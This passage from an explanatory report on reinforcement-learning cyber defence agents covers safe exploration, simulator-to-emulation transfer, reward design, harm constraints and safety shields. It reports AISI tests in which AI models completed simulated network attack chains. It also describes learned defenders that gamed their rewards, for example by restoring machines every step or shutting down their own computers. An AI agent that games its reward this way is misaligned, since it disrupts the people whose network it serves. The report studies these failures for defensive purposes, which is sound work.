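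The slow intrusions cause a different difficulty because their losses come so late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 348 steps away is weighted at about 3% of its size, and a loss 122 days away at practically nothing. A factor closer to 1 would give the distant loss more weight, but the agent would then have to work out which of two million decisions had contributed to it.

Kutscher also reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off of the access to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations that year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so the figure doesn't describe intrusions in general.

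Attackers may soon depend less on human operators too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that current AI models can carry out increasingly complex attack chains on their own. Its tests include a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that, in an early round, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole chain in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

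Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covers results from May 2026 in which Mythos Preview completed the corporate network attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. AISI gave the models access and explicit instructions, and the scores count completed attacks, not time taken, so they don't show that a model would beat the 29-minute average on a defended network. But the results make it harder to assume that an attacker will pause as a human operator does, or follow fixed routines like the scripts the defender trained against.

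### The network changes before learning ends

A defender that spends 58 days learning may finish with a good policy for a network that has since changed. Administrators install software and move services, and attackers change their methods. Kutscher reports that attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of ransomware operations in 2025, double the share in 2024. Ransomware groups also targeted backup systems and deleted backups from cloud storage. A defender that learned the value of Restore while clean backups existed would overestimate it once they were gone.

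Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of change in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, using a dataset of more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. New vulnerabilities arrived in bursts, some stayed open far longer than usual, and the overall pattern shifted over time, so they divided the record into stretches and modelled each separately. Their data concern patching, and intrusions may behave differently. But an intruder's options depend on which vulnerabilities are open, so the response probabilities a defender is trying to learn are likely to shift as well.

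The convergence conditions therefore conflict with readiness. Suppose an agent averages 1,000 immediate results of an action, using a learning rate of 1/k. If the network then changes, the agent needs another 1,000 trials to move its estimate halfway to the new value. With a fixed rate of 0.1, it would need seven. The fixed rate adapts quickly because it keeps giving new results the same weight, but this also keeps the estimate from settling and violates the condition on the squares.

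The same problem affects exploration. Huang and Zhu suggest keeping ε fairly large throughout so that the defender continues to adapt, but in their demonstration they reduced it to zero to show the policy converging. Both choices are reasonable for a honeynet. On a production network, a defender that decides every five seconds with ε at 0.2 would take a random action every 25 seconds on average, or about 70 during an average breakout. If ε falls to zero, the defender stops making random mistakes, but it may never discover that an action it once rejected has become the best one.

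Exploration can also leave the defender unavailable. If each step in Challenge 4 lasted five seconds, an agent that tried Restore as an experiment would be busy for 25 seconds, almost as long as the fastest breakout that CrowdStrike recorded.

Huang and Zhu mention that SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, can make learning more cautious when time in the production system is very harmful. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, even if the agent is about to pick one at random, whereas SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next. SARSA therefore gives lower values to states where a random action can do serious damage, and the agent learns to avoid them. However, the agent has to take some of these damaging actions before it can learn this.

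The more common approach is to separate learning from active defense. Huang and colleagues describe three phases for a learning defender: training, testing, and execution once the policy is good enough. This separation protects the network during training only if the agent trains elsewhere, and it doesn't address changes that occur after the policy is deployed.

### Safe exploration needs prior knowledge

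Better algorithms can learn from fewer trials, and faster computers can shorten training, but neither can reveal that an untried action is disastrous. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Imagine two networks that look identical to the defender. In both, leaving a certain old controller alone earns half a point per step. In one network, isolating the controller shuts the intruder out and earns a full point per step from then on. In the other, isolating it ruins the controller permanently and earns nothing from then on. If the agent isolates the controller after τ steps, its regret after T steps is

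0.5 τ on the network where isolation helps, because the agent waited, and

0.5 (T − τ) on the network where isolation is ruinous.

The two losses add up to 0.5 T whatever τ is (an agent that never isolates the controller has τ = T). So on at least one of the networks the agent loses 0.25 T or more, and its average loss per step doesn't shrink as T grows. No way of choosing τ avoids this, because nothing the agent sees before the trial distinguishes the networks, though an engineer who knew the controller could tell the agent which network it is on.

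*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can decline to act. Declining always earns zero, while acting earns at most one point but can lose any amount. If every situation is far from anything the agent knows, there is no safe way to explore, and regret can't grow more slowly than time. But if the situations keep coming from the same distribution, an agent that declines to act in unfamiliar ones can keep its regret growing more slowly than time.

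A network defender can't borrow this caution directly, because doing nothing isn't harmless while an intruder is at work.

An agent could learn about dangerous actions from mild ones, but only by assuming that different machines respond alike. After isolating a few workstations and seeing users lose their connections, it could reasonably guess what isolating a critical server would do. Its trials on workstations can't confirm that servers respond the same way, so someone has to supply that assumption, usually through the way the program represents machines and measures their similarity.

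*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) distinguishes its approach from work that gives the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid catastrophe, mostly by setting limits on its expected costs. In the paper's approach, the agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and asks a mentor for help. The approach also relies on a measure of how similar two states are, and its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state description. This guarantee could be too weak to use for a defender that watches dozens of signals.

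An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), proves that the total chance of catastrophe over the whole run goes to zero for an agent that never gets a reset. Many older results imply only that the average chance per step goes to zero. A useful guarantee has to cover the total, because on a network that runs all year, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe at each of a million steps looks small on average but makes at least one catastrophe almost certain.

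*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proposes leaving exploration to a mentor, who may be far from optimal, and argues that the agent could learn to outperform the mentor without exploring on its own. However, the network's owner has to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster that reckless exploration would risk.

Even the honeypot defender started with some knowledge. Huang and Zhu gave it the value of ejecting an intruder, the one action that permanently ends an engagement, so it didn't have to eject anyone to learn that value. They advise that a defender without this knowledge should try ejection sparingly, because each trial also ends the learning.

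## Training in a simulator before touching the network

An engineer who knows how a network responds to each action can build those responses into a simulator and let the agent make its mistakes there. The agent can rebuild the simulated operational server a thousand times without interrupting anyone's work. But it also learns from any errors in the simulator, and those errors start to do damage once the agent defends a real network.

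### From simulator to production network

Researchers can train and test a defender in a simulator, in an emulation, or on the production network, in increasing order of realism. A simulator imitates the network with abstract rules, while an emulation runs real software on virtual machines.

*CybORG* describes a program whose developers define every action twice, once for simulation and once for emulation. In the simulator, an exploit is a rule that marks the target as compromised if it runs the vulnerable service and the attacker can reach it. In the emulator, the same exploit is a command that tells Metasploit, a standard attack tool, to attack a virtual machine. That command can fail for reasons the developers didn't think to include in the rule.

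Simulators are fast because each step only updates some variables. *CybORG++* (2024), a corrected version of the Challenge 2 program, includes a lightweight copy called MiniCAGE that is up to 1,000 times faster when running many episodes in parallel. Emulation is slower because each step has to wait for real software to run. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defenders on 2 million simulated steps and then tested them on 37 virtual machines, with one decision every 30 seconds. At that pace, the training would have taken almost two years in emulation.

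| | Simulator | Emulation | Production network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | A fraction of a second | About 30 seconds in recent tests | Seconds to minutes |
| Software | Abstract rules | Real | Real |
| Users and attackers | Simple rules, or no users at all | Scripts that operate real programs | People and their tools |
| Recovery from a mistake | Immediate reset | Reload saved machines | Staff repair it, if they can |
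| Cost of a mistake | Almost nothing | Computing time | Lost work, lost data or a missed intruder |

Even resetting an emulated network is slow. Before each two-hour test, Nyberg and colleagues reloaded a saved copy of the whole network and waited half an hour for it to settle. Their 134 tests, including the waits, would take about two weeks if run one after another.

Some organisations have built environments at several levels of realism. Hicks and colleagues describe four from a programme of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator for trying out ideas quickly. PrimAITE is a more detailed simulator that can represent which machines need to exchange information. Imaginary Yak emulates a network with containers and virtual machines, and PalisAIDE adds physical hardware. The programme had some success moving an agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE,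 but this took a lot of engineering.

### Building a simulator from measurements

Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, base their simulator's rules on measurements rather than an engineer's guesses. Their platform, the Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE), starts with an emulated copy of the important parts of a network. They run attacks and ordinary use on the copy, fit a statistical model to what they record, train a policy in a simulator based on that model, and test the policy on the copy. In his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), Hammar also uses the emulated copy to refine the policy after training.

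*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) applied the method to a network of 31 devices behind a public gateway. Simulated clients used its web servers, databases and other services, while an attacker scanned machines, guessed passwords and exploited known weaknesses. The defender had seven actions, which it could only take in a fixed order. The first revoked user certificates, the next ones dropped more and more suspicious traffic, and the last blocked the gateway, which stopped any attack but also cut off every client. The defender only had to learn when to take the next action, a much smaller problem than choosing among the 145 actions in Challenge 2.

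Hammar and Stadler counted the alerts in each of 23,000 30-second steps, about eight days of network time, giving more weight to serious alerts. They then fitted one probability distribution, f(o | 0), to the counts from steps without an intrusion and another, f(o | 1), to the counts from steps with one. Most counts were below 1,000 in both cases, so a typical count wasn't enough to tell whether an intruder was present. Very large counts were much more common during intrusions.

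**Building the simulator.** The simulated network has only three states: no intrusion, an intrusion in progress, and the end of the episode. At each step the simulator draws an alert count from the distribution for the current state. The defender uses the count to update b, its estimate of the probability that an intrusion is under way:

b / (1 − b) = [p / (1 − p)] × [f(o | 1) / f(o | 0)]

Here p is the probability the agent assigned to an intrusion before seeing the count o. Suppose p is 20% and the count is four times as likely during an intrusion as without one. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so b is 50%.

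The defender receives a penalty for every step in which it lets an intrusion continue. It also receives a penalty of R/l if it acts when there is no intrusion, where R is a constant and l is the number of actions it has left. The penalty is therefore R/7 for needlessly revoking certificates, when l is 7, and the full R for needlessly blocking the gateway, when l is 1.

Hammar and Stadler proved that, against any given attacker, the defender can respond optimally by taking its next action once the estimated probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold. The learning program therefore needs to find only seven thresholds, one for each action. The proof assumes, roughly, that a higher alert count always points more strongly towards an intrusion, which nearly held in their measurements. To find the thresholds, the program shifts them all in a random direction and simulates the result, does the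 same in the opposite direction, and moves them towards whichever scored better.

The attacker learns too. It sees everything the defender sees and chooses when to start and stop the intrusion. In each round, both sides learn a best response to the mixture of strategies the other has used so far. This procedure, called fictitious self-play, approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

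One run of 500 rounds took about 5 hours in the simulator. Testing the policies in emulation added about 12 hours, even though the emulation ran only 5 test episodes per round and the simulator ran 500 episodes per round.

Intrusions lasted two steps on average, or about a minute, under the learned policy. They lasted three steps under a rule that acted once Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, had dropped 100 packets. A rule that acted on any alert brought the average close to zero, but only because it tended to use up all its actions, including blocking the gateway, before an intrusion began. The learned policy blocked the most attack traffic of the three and slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule.

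The policies scored almost the same in emulation as in the simulator. Hammar and Stadler hadn't tried them on the target network "due to safety reasons", but they argue that this agreement gives confidence that the policies would work there. However, they fitted the simulator to alerts from the same emulation they used for the test, which weakens this evidence. The agreement shows that two distributions described the test network well, but not that the test network behaves like a company's. The simulated clients arrived at a constant average rate and picked their tasks at random, while real employees' activity changes with working hours, lunch breaks and monthly tasks such as payroll.

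*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), a later account of the platform, claims near-optimal results across several security tasks in an environment that approximates an operational system ("semi-operational" in the abstract).

### The 66% success rate was for attackers

*CybORG* reports a 66% success rate in a 2021 test of transfer from simulator to emulator. Every agent in the test was an attacker, so the result is weak evidence of how well defenders would transfer. The paper leaves training defenders to future work.

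The network had three hosts, one of them the attacker's own machine. Each agent had to gain full control of a Windows server, which took at least seven steps. Training ended when the agent could do this in the simulator within ten steps. The developers then ran 21 trained agents ten times each on virtual machines, and the agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs.

Almost half the agents succeeded every time, and four never did. In one failed run, the agent skipped the step that routes an attack around the firewall. The developers think it had probably learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that the emulator didn't reproduce.

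This pattern suggests that emulation is useful for screening, since ten trial runs were enough to identify the four agents that never worked. The pattern can't be used to estimate how safely a defender would transfer. A defender's failure can do more harm than an attacker's wasted attempt because it may shut down a healthy server, and the test network had no users who would notice the outage.

*NASimEmu* (2023) also moved an attacker from a simulator to an emulated network, this time with ten virtual hosts. The agent recovered the sensitive data it was looking for, but it usually repeated failed actions because the failure hadn't changed its observation. A defender that did the same could keep sending a command that isn't working while the intruder continues the attack.

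### A defender on an emulated network

Nyberg and colleagues ran a much more relevant test of defenders, on a network four times the size of the one in *NASimEmu*. Its 37 machines are modelled on those of an organisation that maintains equipment, buys spare parts and pays salaries. Simulated users exchange email, open files and log in remotely. An automated attacker called Lore spends two hours trying to take over machines. In its Guided setting, it targets only machines on the fastest path to the payroll server. In its Exploratory setting, it picks targets more randomly and has more actions available.

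The defender can shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network, and it can't undo either action. At each step it pays for every machine the attacker controls and for every machine it has disabled itself. One learned defender, trained in a simulator without detection errors, always received correct alerts. Another trained with a 1% rate of both false and missed alerts. Five people with experience in log analysis also tried the task. These are the average scores with simulated users present, where zero is perfect:

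| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| No action | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Trained without detection errors | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Trained with detection errors | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| Human operators | −2,956 | −2,875 |

The defender trained without detection errors did worse than no defender against both attackers, and again in tests without simulated users. It was good at stopping the attacker. Against the Guided attacker, only about 1,400 of the 13,205 points it lost were for compromised machines, and nearly all the rest were for machines it had disabled itself.

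The defender loses 5 points for every step an office computer is off, and a test has 240 steps. If it shuts one down at the start because of a false alert and leaves it off, it loses 1,200 points. Three such mistakes lose more points than the whole Guided attack does when nobody responds.

Training with detection errors helped a great deal. The defender trained this way beat the other learned defender and the fixed rule in every condition, and it beat inaction against the Exploratory attacker. But its scores against that attacker varied widely, and inaction was still better against the Guided attacker. The simulator had also produced too few false alerts. For each attacker action that could trigger an alert, the chance of a false alert was 1.7% per step without users and 3.3% with them, more than three times the rate in training.

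The human operators lost about as much as a defender that did nothing against the Guided attacker, and far less than any other defender against the Exploratory one. Only two or three people faced each attacker, so the exact scores mean little, but they show that much better play was possible with the same two actions.

### What simulators leave out

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between training and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the imitation network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap comes from translating a network into the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that a learning program needs. Training on a production network would close the virtualisation gap, but the modelling gap would remain, because a defender that receives one bit per machine will still miss most of what is happening.

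Nyberg and colleagues ran into both gaps while they prepared their tests.

Alerts sometimes arrived late, from machines the defender had already shut down. In Challenge 2, a step has no fixed length and every action finishes within it, so an agent never receives outdated information. Hicks and colleagues point out that real actions may take seconds, minutes or longer and can overlap with each other and with the attack. They also advise against making the attacker and defender take turns, since an agent can learn to depend on an order that doesn't exist on a real network.

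Commands to disable a machine sometimes failed to run, for instance because the monitoring system's queue was full. The software that connected the defender to the network assumed these commands had worked and removed the machine from the defender's view. An intruder could therefore still control a machine that the defender no longer considered.

The first version of the blocking action cut a machine off from the rest of the network, including the server that collected alerts, so the defender stopped receiving alerts from any machine it blocked. The researchers also gave the defender an action for deleting compromised user accounts, but withdrew it because the attacker usually took over the administrator's account, and deleting that account broke the machine.

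The simulated users could originally turn on a computer that was off, as a person would, so they kept undoing the defender's shutdowns. The researchers removed this ability, which made the experiment manageable but less like a real office.

For several rounds, a fault kept the attacker from working properly, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the error only when they compared the defenders' results with those from taking no action. Once the attacker worked, switching between its Guided and Exploratory settings changed every defender's score more than any other factor they varied. Both settings are automated routines that don't adapt to the defender. Hammar and Stadler's attacker adapts only its start and stop times, and its attack is a random sequence of commands from a fixed list.

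### Making the training environment more realistic

One response is to add what the simulator lacks. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) gave the Challenge 2 defender three actions that human operators have: Patch, Isolate and Unisolate. They removed Monitor because the simulator already runs it after every step, and the decoys because they thought these belonged in a separate environment set up in advance.

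The Isolate action disconnects a machine from all others. The defender receives a penalty of 0.2 for a user machine, 0.4 for an enterprise server and 0.5 for an operational machine. An intruder on an isolated machine can't move to other machines but is still there when Unisolate reconnects the machine, so the defender has to clean it first. The defender therefore learns to isolate, clean and then reconnect a machine, which it couldn't learn in the original challenge.

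Patch is less realistic. Each machine has a patch score between 0 and 1, the probability that an attempt to exploit it or gain higher privileges on it will fail. Patch raises the score by 0.3, and each attempt lowers it by 0.35. A machine patched once has a 30% chance of resisting the next attempt, after which the protection is gone. Tholl and colleagues intended this reduction to represent the attacker's reconnaissance and to stop the defender from relying on Patch too much. A real software update doesn't wear off when the machine is attacked, so an agent trained in this simulator could learn to patch the same machine over and over.

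They also changed what the agent observes and how it is scored. The observation now includes each machine's patch score and whether it is isolated, along with the number of isolated and compromised machines. The reward r becomes

r′ = 5 (r + 13.1) / 13.1 − 2.5

where −13.1 was the worst result of a random policy over 100,000 steps. A perfect step now earns 2.5 points instead of zero. In episodes of equal length this doesn't change which policy is best, but Tholl and colleagues expected it to make good and bad actions easier to tell apart during training. A PPO agent learned about equally well in the old and new environments. That shows the extra actions don't prevent learning, but all the tests took place in the simulator, so the results can't show whether the agent would do better on a real network.

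Hicks and colleagues would start with the real network. They advise designers to write down what the defender must protect, which services must stay available and what the attacker is likely to do, then build the smallest environment that keeps the important causes and effects. They also advise checking this environment against real or emulated machines before adding detail. They are wary of custom simulators of medium realism, which can be complicated and still get the network's behaviour wrong.

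Their other recommendations address many of the failures Nyberg and colleagues encountered. Observations should come from monitoring tools a real defender would have, with realistic noise and delay, and should let the agent find out whether its action worked. User activity should follow real logs where possible. Attackers should vary, change tactics and, if feasible, learn alongside the defender. Researchers should repeat training from several random starting points and measure what happens to the network as well as the reward, because an agent can collect a high reward without defending anything useful.

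### Does simulation only postpone exploration?

Even a well-trained agent will run into the simulator's mistakes once it is on the real network. For example, isolating the old controller from the earlier example either shuts the intruder out or permanently ruins the controller, and whoever builds the simulator has to program one of these outcomes. If the builder chooses correctly, the agent never needs to try the dangerous action on the real controller. But if the builder wrongly programs isolation as safe, the agent will start out treating a ruinous action as a good one, which is worse than having no information about its effect.

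Researchers can reduce this risk by training on many different networks, so that the agent doesn't depend on the details of one. Nyberg and colleagues varied the network's layout and the attacker's behaviour and starting point during training. They also described the network to the agent as a set of related objects instead of a fixed list, so machines could be added or removed without retraining. Removing some of three particular machines before a test made no significant difference to any defender's score. None of the three was on the Guided attacker's route, so this was a mild change and doesn't show how well the defenders would perform on unfamiliar networks.

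A policy trained on varied networks may be best on average without being best on any one of them. The defender trained with detection errors chose to wait 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the one trained without them. Waiting more often avoided many needless shutdowns, but in some tests it let the attacker reach the office computers. Variety also can't correct a mistake that every training network shares. If none of them contains a controller that isolation can ruin, training doesn't teach the agent to be careful with the real one.

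A more faithful simulator addresses the problem more directly. In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) generate a simulator automatically from an emulated network and report that agents trained in it transfer fully back to the emulation. This removes much of the guesswork, but the evidence has the same limit as Hammar and Stadler's, because the agents are tested on the same emulation that the simulator was generated from. A simulator built from recordings can also reproduce only what someone tried while recording. To include the effect of isolating the controller, the researchers would have to isolate an emulated copy of it, and the copy would have to break in the same way as the real one.

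The remaining option is fine-tuning, where the agent keeps learning on the real network after its simulated training. Nyberg and colleagues propose this as a next step, and some groups have already trained small defenders directly in emulation. Fine-tuning can correct errors that did not appear in any simulator. The agent also starts with a competent policy, so it should lose far less than one that starts from nothing.

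Fine-tuning a simulator-trained defender on the real network means exploring there, which simulation was meant to avoid. If Nyberg and colleagues' defender needed 1% as many steps for fine-tuning as it took in the simulator, it would need 20,000, or about a week at one decision every 30 seconds. In their tests, the defender always took the action it rated most probable. To keep learning with PPO, it would have to go back to sampling its actions at random, and on a production network some of those actions could shut down machines that people were using.

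## Constraints and shields that limit what the agent may try

An agent that keeps learning on a production network has to try actions there, so its owner will want to rule out the worst of them. The owner can penalise harmful actions, limit how much harm the agent causes on average, or block particular actions before they reach the network. Only blocking can prevent the agent's first mistake, and it works only if someone can identify that mistake in advance.

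### Why the size of a penalty is hard to set

Penalties determine how much of one harm the agent should accept to avoid another. With the penalties in Challenge 2, the agent does best by accepting up to nine needless rebuilds to prevent one disruption of the operational server. A factory's owner might consider that number far too high or far too low.

The obvious way to make an agent more careful is to enlarge the penalties, but the 2023 study by Bates and colleagues suggests that this can backfire. They retrained the winning Challenge 2 agent with penalties of different sizes, 15 times for each version, and then scored every agent on the original reward. These are the average scores over 100 steps:

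| Penalties used in training | Against B_line | Against Meander |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original (0.1, 1 and 10) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All ten times smaller | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All ten times larger | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1 unchanged, 1 and 10 ten times larger | −15.7 | −42.2 |

The changes hardly mattered against B_line, but against Meander two of the three versions lost about 26 points more than the original. One of these results is surprising, because that version only divided every penalty by ten, which doesn't change which policy is best. Its agents did much worse and learned more slowly, probably because such small penalties gave them too weak a signal. The size of a penalty therefore affects how well the agent learns as well as what it ought to do.

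Three years later, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tried removing most of the penalties. They call the reward values in the Yawning Titan simulator arbitrary. It penalises adding a deceptive machine eight times as heavily as restoring one, and it adds half a point for doing nothing. They compared such dense rewards, which score many events, with sparse ones, which score only one or two. Under their "sparse positive" reward, the agent earns one point for each step in which no machine is compromised, and nothing otherwise. In Challenge 2, it earns the point only if the intruder is also still in the user subnet.

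To compare agents trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines in the middle and at the end of each step, and took the higher number. The usual reward misses a compromise if the defender cleans the machine before the step ends.

They trained 25 agents for each setting and tested each for 1,000 episodes. In Yawning Titan, on simple chains of 2 to 50 machines, the sparse positive agents had 2.7 compromised machines on average. Agents that lost a point for every compromised machine had 6.3, and penalising their actions as well made almost no difference (6.2). The worst agents, with 10.3, lost a point only when the intruder held the entire network. As these agents improve, they lose the whole network less often and so have less to learn from.

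Fewer compromised machines didn't always mean less disruption. When the intruder moved first in each step, agents trained with the sparse positive reward restored a machine in all 100 steps of the episode. That is the best policy if restoring machines carries no penalty, but it would be intolerable on a real network. When the defender moved first, the same reward produced agents that placed decoys in 99% of steps and hardly ever restored a machine.

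The results in MiniCAGE, the fast copy of Challenge 2, were more mixed:

| Per 100-step episode against B_line | Sparse positive reward | Standard reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Restores, all machines | 66.3 | 85.6 |
| Restores, operational server | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

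The sparse positive agents rebuilt the operational server far less often, although nothing in their reward discouraged it. However, their worst 5% of results were clearly worse than under the standard reward, and the intruder disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. These results run against the conclusion by Bates and colleagues that sparse rewards give lower-risk policies.

The standard-reward agents also performed poorly. Their 85.6 Restores, at one point each, lost them about 86 points, whereas the best competition entries lost 11 to 14 points in total against the same intruder. Bates and colleagues did not tune their software's default settings. The experiment shows that an untuned agent can do better with a simple reward than with a complicated one, but it does not show that penalties for disruption are useless.

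No reward, sparse or dense, protects the network while the agent is learning. The agent finds out about a penalty by incurring it.

### Setting a limit on harm

An owner may find it easier to say how much disruption is acceptable than to price it in points. A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) keeps the two apart. Each step produces a reward r and a separate cost c, such as minutes of lost service. Writing J_r(π) for the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is to

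maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the owner's limit.

The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let the algorithm adjust its size. The Lagrangian combines the two totals:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − d ]

For any fixed λ, the agent can train in the ordinary way on the reward r − λc. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost Ĵ_c and updates the multiplier:

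λ ← max( 0, λ + η [ Ĵ_c − d ] )

Suppose the limit is two minutes of lost service per episode, the agent has been causing five, and the step size η is 0.1. The multiplier λ then rises by 0.3, so each lost minute is penalized more heavily in the next batch. If the agent stays below the limit, λ falls. The owner doesn't have to guess how to weigh lost service against stopping the intruder, but must choose a limit that some policy can meet. If no policy can, λ keeps rising until the penalty for outages outweighs the reward for stopping the intruder.

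A limit on the average still allows disasters. Take a limit of one minute of lost logins per episode, and two policies (the numbers are invented):

- Policy A interrupts logins for one minute in every episode.
- Policy B causes no interruption in 999 episodes out of 1,000, and in the remaining one it cuts off logins for 1,000 minutes, nearly 17 hours.

Both policies average exactly one minute, so both satisfy the constraint. A test of 1,000 episodes would miss policy B's outage 37% of the time.

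The limit also doesn't cover the policies the agent follows before reaching the final one. If the first 200 training episodes average 20 minutes of outage each, users lose 4,000 minutes of service before the agent complies. Such losses are likely because the multiplier λ rises only after the algorithm has measured too much harm. Starting with a large λ would help, but the agent would still have to cause some outages to learn which actions lead to them.

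Conditional value at risk (CVaR) deals with part of the first problem. It is the average over the worst outcomes only:

CVaR_α(C) = E[ C | C is among the worst fraction α of outcomes ]

With α at 5%, policy A has a CVaR of one minute. For policy B, the worst 50 of 1,000 episodes include one with a 1,000-minute outage and 49 with no outage, so the CVaR is 1,000/50 = 20 minutes. Policy A would therefore meet a five-minute limit on CVaR, while policy B would exceed it. But if the outage happened only once in 50,000 episodes, policy B's CVaR would be 0.4 minutes, and it would also meet the limit.

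Bates and colleagues used CVaR to evaluate agents after training, which produced the "worst 5%" figures above. Other fields already use CVaR as a constraint during training, and Bates and colleagues recommend trying this in cyber defense. An agent would need many episodes to estimate its worst outcomes well, and collecting that many is slow outside a simulator.

### How a shield works out which actions are safe

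A shield checks each action before the computer network carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to construct one automatically from a rule and a rough model of the environment. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the same one can work with a Q-learning table or a neural network.

The rule has to be a safety specification, meaning that something bad must never happen. Engineers write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Take the rule that a company must never be without a working authentication server, the machine that checks people's identities when they log in. If w is the number of working servers, the rule is

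□ (w ≥ 1)

where □ means "at every step".

The model can leave out almost everything about the network and here needs only w and whose turn it is. On its turn, the defender can isolate a server (lowering w by one), bring one back (raising w by one), or do something else that leaves w unchanged. The intruder can then take down at most one server.

The shield's designer treats the problem as a game in which the intruder tries to break the rule and the defender tries to keep it. A program collects the defender's losing positions, starting with those in which the rule is already broken. It adds any position where it's the intruder's turn and at least one move leads to a losing position, and any position where it's the defender's turn and every move does. It repeats this step until there are no more positions to add.

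With the authentication servers, the program starts with w = 0. It adds w = 1 on the intruder's turn, because the intruder can take down the last server. It doesn't add w = 1 on the defender's turn, because the defender can still bring a server back. No other position qualifies, so the program stops. If L is the set of losing positions, the allowed actions in position s are

Allowed(s) = { a : next(s, a) is not in L }

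The defender must therefore always leave at least two servers working. The table compares this with a simpler model in which servers stay up unless the defender isolates them.

| Working servers | If only the defender can take servers down | If the intruder can take down one per turn |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Anything except isolating it | Only bringing a server back |
| 2 | May isolate one | Anything except isolating one |
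| 3 | May isolate one | May isolate one |

A simple check for the last working server would let the defender isolate one of two, which in the game is already too late if the intruder can crash the other. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the need to plan ahead with a 100-litre water tank. Its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, and up to two litres flow in each second, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Similarly, a Restore in Challenge 4 takes five steps, and a shield would have to allow for everything the intruder could do during them.

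The shield's guarantee holds only while the network behaves as the model allows. The model allows only one failure per turn, so a faulty software update that crashes all three servers at once breaks the rule even though the shield worked as designed. A designer could add simultaneous crashes to the model, but then the defender would have no way to win, and the program could only report that no safe policy exists.

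### Masking an action or correcting it

A shield can act before the agent chooses or afterwards. If it acts before, it masks the forbidden actions and the agent picks from what remains. With PPO, a simple way to do this is to set the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescale the others:

π′(a | o) = π(a | o) / Σ π(b | o), summed over the allowed actions b

Random exploration then happens only among allowed actions. KEEP, the Challenge 4 defender described earlier, uses a much simpler check of this type when it withholds orders from busy agents.

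A shield that acts after the agent chooses an action replaces that action if it's unsafe. This also works with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. During training, however, the designer has to decide how to reward the agent for an action that was replaced. The designer can penalise the original choice or give it the reward the replacement earned. The second option doesn't teach the agent about the danger, because it rewards the unsafe action as if it had worked.

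Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions in one step. In one experiment, a robot had to visit coloured areas of a 9 × 9 grid without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. The shielded robot learned faster than an unshielded one. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the best score, consistent with the problem described in Challenge 2.

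In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In a submarine video game, a shield prevented the forbidden moves without changing the score. These cases were favourable because the program had the locations of the walls and, in the grid worlds, an exact model.

A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems can also converge with a shield, because the network and the shield together form a new decision problem in which unsafe actions are unavailable. For this to hold, the shield must choose replacement actions consistently, and the agent must see the shield's state if the rule depends on past events. The agent then converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may be poor if the rules are too strict.

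The owner can't safely remove the shield once training ends, because an agent that was always blocked from isolating the last authentication server may still rate that action highly. The owner would notice this only by counting how often the shield intervened.

### A defender that checks its plans with a solver

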